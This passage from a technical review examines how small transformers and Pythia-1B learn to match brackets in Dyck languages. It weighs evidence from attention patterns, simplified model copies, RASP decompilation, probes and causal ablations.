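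The comparison with random patterns does not show that the trained patterns are close to random. Random patterns spread their weight thinly, which makes them fairly similar to one another. Two rows that put all their weight on different positions differ by 2, so the variation on a string of 16 symbols could reach about 30. When Wen and colleagues repeated the experiment with prefixes instead of complete strings, the variation rose to 11.92 with positions and 14.51 without them, because some networks attended mainly to the current position and others to the start of the string. The figure of 2.20 is still good evidence that training does not lead to a single pattern, since networks that all had the same stack-like attention would score near zero.

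The disagreement is also confined to the later layers. In further experiments, the variation in the first layer of two-layer networks was between 0.05 and 0.18, compared with 7.0 to 9.3 in the second. In three-layer networks, first-layer attention was close to uniform. Uniform attention fits the depth-counting step that Yao and colleagues proposed, but it is not enough to confirm it.

A clear attention pattern can also be misleading. Wen and colleagues trained some transformers to copy bracket strings, a task that needs no attention to other positions because the residual stream at each position already holds that position's symbol. In one four-layer network with over 96% accuracy, one layer still attended to closing brackets and another to particular bracket types, which an observer might well have taken as evidence of parsing.

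Wen and colleagues tested networks on prefixes of 400 to 500 symbols, about 16 times the training length, and accuracy was far from perfect. Among networks with a minimal first layer, those that violated the balance condition more did worse. They then used the condition to improve training, adding a penalty for any difference between a network's outputs on a string and its outputs on the same string preceded by a block of nested, fully matched brackets. Such a block should not affect what comes next. The penalty reduced the balance violation and improved length generalization. In the experiments on prefixes the penalty helped again, but the violation no longer predicted which networks would do well on long strings.

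### How much the argument covers

The theorems rest on assumptions that most transformers do not meet. They assume squared error, whereas the experiments use cross-entropy, as language models do. With cross-entropy, a perfect model would need infinitely large weights to give illegal brackets a probability of exactly zero. The theorems also do not fully carry over to a standard GPT layer, which adds the residual stream to the attention output before normalizing. As the string gets longer, the uniform average shrinks towards zero while the residual stream does not, so the stack information fades. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that, in such a network, cancellation is still necessary for perfect predictions at every length but no longer sufficient.

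A more serious difficulty is that the minimal first layer rules out consistent stack-like attention from the outset. The strings `( ) [ ( )` and `[ ] ( ( )` both end in `)` at depth 1, and both contain a `(` and a `[` that opened at depth 1, but the stack top is `[` in the first and `(` in the second. If the first layer passes on only type and depth, the ratio between the weights on these two brackets has to be the same in both strings, so the head cannot single out the stack top in both. Only the standard networks can therefore show whether training favours stack-like attention, and their patterns did vary.

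Wen and colleagues defend their assumption that the first layer does not pass on positions by arguing that a less restricted network has more solutions. This argument is right about the existence of solutions that aren't stack-like, but it does not extend the balance condition to networks whose first layer also passes on positions.

How often stack-like attention appears also depends on the set-up. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues found it in two-layer, one-head transformers trained on Dyck-(20,10), as did Sharma and colleagues in 2026. Limited network width may be one reason. The summing method with a separate direction for every type and depth needs 8 directions for Dyck-(2,4), which fit easily into a width of 50. For Dyck-(20,10) it needs 200, but the network of Friedman and colleagues had a width of only 32. That network might fit the 200 directions by letting them overlap, but looking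 up the stack top needs far less space.

These results don't make transformers uninterpretable in general. The uniform-attention network is easy to understand when its values and attention are considered together, and the balance condition itself involves the embeddings, keys and queries at once. Wen and colleagues state that researchers can still understand a particular model at the circuit level, meaning how its parts work together. Their slides for the paper conclude cautiously that transformers "may not be interpretable by inspecting individual parts". The paper's title would be an overstatement without the word "myopic".

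### Simplified copies of a network

Researchers who study more than one component usually have to simplify what they find, for example by plotting 32-dimensional vectors in two dimensions or sorting them into a few clusters. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested whether these simplified descriptions still predict what the network does on unfamiliar strings.

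They trained their transformers on 200,000 strings. Plots of the second layer's keys and queries looked much like the depth-matching construction by Yao and colleagues. A vector's direction showed the depth, and its length grew with position, which favours the latest bracket at the right depth. They measured closing accuracy on bracket pairs at least ten positions apart. Accuracy was perfect on new strings whose sequence of openings and closings had appeared in training with other bracket types, nearly perfect on unseen sequences, and about 75% on strings nested more deeply than in training.

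Friedman and colleagues then built a working copy of the network from each simplified description. One copy kept only the main directions of variation in the second layer's keys and queries. Another replaced each key and query with the centre of its cluster. A third gave all the attention to the highest-scoring position.

With only four dimensions left, the first copy made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar sequences but differed considerably on unseen ones, which the original handled almost perfectly. The cluster copy had the same weakness. Both preserved coarse features, such as whether the depth is odd or even, but lost finer distinctions between depths. When the simplified head picked the wrong position, it was typically off by an even number of steps.

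The third copy erred in the opposite direction, matching the original on everything except deeper strings, where it did slightly better. On these strings, the original often still gave its highest attention weight to the right bracket but gave too much weight to others. Judging a network only by the highest attention weight in each row, as the compatibility measure of Ebrahimi and colleagues does, would hide this kind of failure.

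The copies were unreliable even on new strings drawn from the training distribution. Nearly all such strings have unseen sequences, and the results on them were almost identical to those on long unseen sequences. Friedman and colleagues present these gaps as failures outside the training distribution, but the familiar sequences were an unusually easy test, with at most 30 symbols.

The problem also appears in models of code. In four-layer transformers trained on Java, reducing a head's dimensions did more damage on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on new Java functions. The gap was larger for closing brackets and repeated words than for spaces and keywords. More deeply nested Java showed no such gap, perhaps because the surrounding code also gives clues about which bracket comes next.

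### Whole networks as short programs

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) tried to describe whole networks at once. RASP is a family of programming languages, including C-RASP, whose operations mirror those of a transformer. Their method first rewrites the network as a program with a separate variable for every path that information can take through the layers. This step requires that replacing each layer normalization with a linear map has little effect on the network's behaviour.

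At this stage, the program for a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string had 16,201,616 lines. The method then deletes whatever has little effect on the output and, where it can, replaces the remaining matrices with simple rules such as "attend where the key equals the query". This reduced the program to three lines. Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if the short program makes the same prediction as the network at every position on at least 90% of test strings.

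The networks were trained on strings of up to about 50 symbols and tested on strings of up to 150. Decompilation succeeded for nine of the 14 formal languages on which the networks generalized to the longer strings, and failed for all three on which they did not. The languages included Dyck languages with one bracket type and a depth limit. Decompilation produced programs for Dyck-(1,2), Dyck-(1,4) and Dyck-(1,12), but failed for Dyck-(1,3), where the linear replacement for layer normalization did not work.

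The program for Dyck-(1,4) is the shortest, with four lines. It averages over all positions with equal weight, which gives the shares of start symbols, opening brackets and closing brackets. It then applies three rules:

- An opening bracket is legal if openings exceed closings by less than four times the share of the start symbol.
- A closing bracket is legal if openings exceed closings.
- The string may end if the two are equal.

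After `( ( )`, the shares for the start symbol, opening brackets and closing brackets are 1/4, 2/4 and 1/4. The opening share exceeds the closing share by 1/4, which equals the start symbol's share, so the depth is 1 and either bracket may follow. For Dyck-(1,2) and Dyck-(1,12), the attention gives opening and closing brackets different weights, so the programs need more complicated rules.

The four-line program is easy to read as a whole, even though its attention is uniform and a reader could learn nothing from that pattern alone. This supports the distinction Wen and colleagues draw between inspecting one part and understanding a particular model. However, the programs handle only one bracket type, so they show how a trained network can track depth but not how it finds the type of the bracket on top of the stack.

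Huang and colleagues also ran the simplification on strings of the same lengths as the test strings, up to 150 symbols, so the 90% agreement may not hold for strings longer than that. When they matched programs to networks only on the training lengths, they could decompile some of the networks that did not generalize, but those programs might not match the networks' behaviour on longer strings.

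## What interventions show about the information a network uses

Sharma and colleagues removed information from two-layer, one-head transformers while the networks were running, to test which information their predictions depend on. The basic networks, with widths of 16, 32 and 64, learned Dyck-(20,10), and four others learned harder languages with up to 40 bracket types and a depth limit of up to 18. On pairs whose brackets are at least ten positions apart, closing accuracy was 98.2% to 100% for the basic networks and above 99.8% for the others.

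### Masking one attention link

Second-layer attention in these networks is strongly stack-like. The stack top receives at least about 0.98 of the weight, whereas it would receive less than 0.02 if the head spread its attention evenly.

Sharma and colleagues masked only the link to the stack top. On the four harder languages, this lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967 on average, whereas masking a random link lowered it by 0.014. Accuracy fell to about chance. With 20 bracket types it was 4.6%, where guessing among the closing brackets would give 5%, and with 40 types it was 2.2% or 2.7%, where guessing would give 2.5%. These networks seem to have no other route for the bracket's type to reach the prediction.

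Activation patching located the step at which the opening bracket's type reaches the closing position. Sharma and colleagues used strings on which changing the type of an opening bracket had made the network answer incorrectly. Into the run on the changed string, they copied the closing position's vector from the run on the original string. Copying the vector from before the second layer's attention did essentially nothing to restore the right answer, which means that the bracket's type had not yet reached that position. Copying it from after that step always restored the right answer, but they note that this was guaranteed because no later step brings in information from other positions.

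The knockout alone does not prove that a network relies on stack-like attention, because the uniform-attention network of Wen and colleagues would also fail without the link to the stack top. Removing that link would drop the bracket's vector from the sum. The weight of 0.98 makes such a summing method unlikely here.

Not every training run produced this mechanism. One network trained with a different random seed was about as accurate, but its specialized attention was in the first layer. A first-layer head can use only each symbol and its position in the string, so it cannot match depths as in the construction by Yao and colleagues. Sharma and colleagues do not explain how this network works.

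### Whether the network uses depth

Linear probes can partly recover two other quantities from the same networks: depth, and distance in the tree of nested pairs. To test whether these matter, Sharma and colleagues removed the directions that the probes had found. If P is the projection onto those directions, the intervention replaces a residual-stream vector h with h − Ph. Removing depth caused no loss of accuracy on the harder languages. For distance, they removed more and more directions from the 64-dimensional residual stream of a basic network and compared the damage with that from random directions:

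| Directions removed | Accuracy lost, probed directions | Accuracy lost, random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.197 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 0.301 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.485 |
| 16 | 0.316 | 0.625 |
| 32 | 0.458 | 0.751 |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that depth and distance are decodable but not causally necessary. Their experiments support a narrower conclusion, that removing eight or fewer probed directions has almost no effect. When 16 or 32 were removed, the losses for the probed directions varied so much that the averages mean little.

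The distance probe had an R² of −0.17 on ordinary strings, which is worse than always guessing the average. Removing directions that hardly track distance cannot show that the network ignores distance. The depth probe's null result is more credible, because its R² was 0.44 on the basic language and 0.71 to 0.89 on the harder ones. On strings longer or deeper than the probes' training strings, R² was negative for both quantities, while the network stayed at least 99.4% accurate. However, the network, unlike the probes, had trained on strings of such lengths and depths, so this drop is evidence more about the probes than about the network.

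Removing directions can also fail to reveal information that the network uses. A probe identified the type of the stack top from the residual stream with 100% accuracy, yet removing the probe's direction did far less damage than masking the attention link. The output layer receives only the residual stream, so the type must be there for the network to choose the right closing bracket. Information about 20 types can occupy up to 19 dimensions, and removing one direction probably leaves most of it in place. Sharma and colleagues instead interpret the smaller effect as a sign that the network uses the stack top in its attention pattern rather than in the residual stream.

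A more serious problem is that the ablation appears to come too late. It seems to act on the last layer's output, where the probes were fitted, after the second layer's attention has found the top of the stack. By then, even a network that matches depths, as in the construction by Yao and colleagues, needs only the bracket's type, so deleting depth would not hurt its performance.

In a further experiment, Sharma and colleagues intervened earlier in the network, removing the probed directions from the second layer's queries and keys and recalculating the attention weights. Removing 8, 16 and 32 dimensions lowered the weight on the stack top by 0.78, 0.82 and 0.89. They accept that "the decodable geometry is likely consumed by the attention mechanism". However, they report no comparison with random directions, even though removing eight random directions from the residual stream cut accuracy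 by almost half. They also fitted the directions at the end of the network rather than at the second layer's input, where the same directions may encode different information.

A better test would remove depth from the residual stream between the two layers and run the second layer on what is left, with the removal of random directions as a control. The evidence so far suggests that these networks do not need depth once they have retrieved the stack top. The query and key results are weak evidence that they need depth to retrieve it.

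### Counter languages, where depth is the answer

In *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2025), Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn showed that probes can recover depth from transformers trained on Dyck-1 and Shuffle-k, but they did not claim that the networks use it. In *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, Singh (2026) tested whether networks trained on counter languages do use it, and found that removing a single depth direction ruined a network's predictions.

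Shuffle-k interleaves k separate Dyck-1 strings, one for each bracket type, so `( [ ) ]` is legal. A network can handle it with one counter per type, without tracking which open bracket came last. After `( [`, Dyck-2 allows only `]` as a closing bracket, but Shuffle-2 also allows `)` because both counts are above zero.

Singh trained one-layer transformers with four heads to output the full set of legal next symbols at every position, which they did perfectly on validation strings. Singh then fitted a linear probe for the depth of each bracket type and removed the main direction in the probe's weights from the networks' final hidden states. The share of strings with every prediction right fell to nearly zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Accuracy at individual positions fell less sharply. The whole-string score is very sensitive, since 95% accuracy at each position, with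 independent errors, would leave only about 8% of 50-symbol strings entirely right.

The difference between the tasks can explain why Singh's findings disagree with those of Sharma and colleagues. In Shuffle-k, a closing bracket is legal exactly when the depth for its type is above zero, so depth almost gives the answer. Singh removed depth just before the decoder, the final step that turns hidden states into predictions, and did not rerun the transformer. The resulting collapse shows that the decoder relies on depth, but not that earlier computation does. It is also not evidence for a stack rather than a set of counters. In Dyck-(20,10), choosing the closing bracket in the last step requires a bracket type, and depth can help only in earlier steps. Singh proposes intervening in the middle of the network next, and the Dyck-(20,10) networks need the same test.

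### Why attention patterns differ between studies

The consistent stack-like attention that Sharma and colleagues found contrasts with the varied patterns that Wen and colleagues reported for networks that also had two layers and one head per layer. The two studies differ in many other ways (figures in brackets are for the harder languages):

| | Wen and colleagues | Sharma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
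| Bracket types | 2 | 20 (up to 40) |
| Depth limit | 4 | 10 (up to 18) |
| Training strings | under 28 symbols | 22 to 512 symbols |
| Network width | 50 | 16, 32 or 64 (64) |
| Position encoding | a single number, or none | a learned vector for each position |
| Second-layer attention | varied, mostly not stack-like | stack-like, with one known exception |

No study has changed these factors one at a time, so the cause is unknown. String length is a plausible cause, because errors from imperfect cancellation build up over a long string, and a head that ignores matched pairs avoids them. Limited width is another, since the summing method would need 720 separate directions for Dyck-(40,18). Very long training is a less likely cause. Sharma and colleagues trained their basic networks for 500,000 steps, but attention was already stack-like by step 5,000 in the one network whose training they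 tracked.

Sharma and colleagues trained only about a dozen networks in all, far fewer than Wen and colleagues, and still found one with a different mechanism. Their results show what particular networks rely on, but not that training on Dyck languages generally leads to stack-like attention.

### A bracket circuit in a pretrained model

All these networks learned only bracket languages. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) looked for a bracket-matching mechanism in Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters and 154 public training checkpoints. They gave the model strings of brackets after the prefix "Brackets:".

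With four bracket types and a depth limit of 16, the finished model's closing accuracy was 59.5%. This understates its ability, because the model chose from its whole vocabulary and an opening bracket was also legal at 89% of the scored positions. Opening brackets made up 77% of the errors. When only the four closing brackets were compared, the model ranked the right one first 86% of the time.

Pythia-1B has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and a feed-forward network, which makes 144 components. Ji and colleagues set the output of each component to zero in turn, then searched for a small set that would restore most of the model's preference for the right closing bracket. With the help of probes, attention patterns and patching, they assigned 26 components to five stages:

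1. The first layer's feed-forward network and eight heads encode the current symbol.
2. The feed-forward networks of layers 2 to 6 and three heads in layers 2 and 3 update a representation of the stack.
3. Five heads in layers 8, 10 and 15 retrieve the type of the stack top.
4. The feed-forward network of layer 12 turns this type into a closing bracket.
5. The feed-forward networks of layers 14 to 16 shape the final prediction, on average by pushing against the right answer.

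To test the second stage, Ji and colleagues fitted a simple code for the stack. The code is the sum of a constant and two vectors for each filled slot, one marking the slot as filled and one for the type of bracket in it. After `( [ ]`, for example, only the first slot is filled, so the code is the constant plus the vectors for "slot 1 filled" and "round bracket in slot 1". For six slots and four bracket types, such codes span 24 dimensions.

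Removing these 24 dimensions from the outputs of the eight components in the second stage lowered closing accuracy on new strings from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing random subspaces of the same size left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%. The ablation acts before the heads that retrieve the bracket type, so those heads have to work without the removed information. To check that the ablation did what they intended, Ji and colleagues used a separate probe for the contents of individual stack slots. It lost 20 to 34 percentage points, compared with about two at most for a random subspace.

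This experiment gives stronger evidence that a network uses a stack representation than either of the late ablations in small models. But the 24 dimensions hold both the number of filled slots (the depth) and the bracket types in them, so the experiment does not show whether the model needs depth separately from type.

A high score for a depth probe is evidence that a network has learned to track depth only if an untrained copy scores much lower. In strings with two bracket types, a linear probe on an early layer recovered depth with an R² of 0.864 before training, probably because attention with random weights averages fairly evenly over earlier symbols, which gives a rough count of opening and closing brackets. By contrast, the R² of the probe for the number of positions back to the stack top rose from 0.034 to 0.684 over training.

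The retrieval step looks much less precise in Pythia-1B than in the small networks. Ji and colleagues found that one head in layer 15 put only about 0.18 of its attention on the matching opening bracket. When they replaced the key at that position with one from a bracket of another type, the weight fell to 0.06. The head responds to the bracket's content, but its attention is not stack-like by the standard of the small networks.

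Ablating one head at a time is unreliable in a model of this size because the heads are redundant. At step 32,000 of training, zeroing all eight first-layer heads together lowered the model's preference for the correct closing bracket by 2.80, measured as a difference in scores before the softmax. The effects of zeroing them one at a time summed to only 0.08. The result also depends on what replaces the heads' outputs. In the finished model, zeroing these heads lowered the preference by 1.78, but replacing their outputs with the average output at each position lowered it by only 0.14, so most of what they contribute on bracket strings doesn't depend on which brackets appear.

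Ji and colleagues also removed the stack dimensions while the model processed brackets in natural contexts, which lowered closing accuracy from 83.6% to 58.2%. This suggests that the code they had fitted on artificial strings partly carries over to natural contexts, though the test had only 177 closing brackets. They mainly wanted to test whether a measure from singular learning theory, of how tightly a model's behaviour constrains its weights, identifies the same important components as ablation. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.64 on artificial strings but only 0.16 in natural contexts.

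### From brackets to natural language

Sharma and colleagues tried their method on subject-verb agreement, which requires matching a verb to its subject across up to three distracting phrases, as in "the key to the cabinets is". They trained four small transformers from scratch on sentences built from a template. Masking the link from verb to subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance in three of them, and the fourth failed only when they masked the link in both layers. The template removes most of the other cues in English, which leaves the model few ways to choose the verb except by retrieving the subject. The test therefore shows that the mechanism also works outside bracket languages, but it doesn't show that language models use it on ordinary text.

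To test whether training on brackets helps a model learn language, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, trained models briefly on formal languages before ordinary text, a step they call pre-pretraining. A one-billion-parameter model that started with Shuffle-k strings needed 33% fewer training tokens to reach the same loss as one that started with text. Shuffle-k helped more than Dyck-k, even though brackets in Shuffle-k can cross. In a smaller model, they identified the half of the attention heads that mattered most for the bracket strings. After training on text, the model did better with only these heads than with a random half, so it had reused them. They concluded that models learn about hierarchical structure from brackets, and that this learning carries over to grammar.

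*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the benefit but disputed the explanation. Starting with Shuffle-k still improved scores on general benchmarks for models with up to seven billion parameters and up to 100 billion training tokens. It improved recall of word lists from earlier in a text in all 12 combinations of model size and training data, and the gain was stable across checkpoints in seven of them. Gains on a test of grammatical judgement were stable in only one. Patterns from cellular automata, which have no nesting, helped about as much as brackets, while a task that only required removing duplicate symbols hurt performance. Yamaguchi and colleagues infer that models benefit from practice at finding a specific earlier position, which bracket matching happens to provide. However, they tested only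 four synthetic tasks and ran most settings once.
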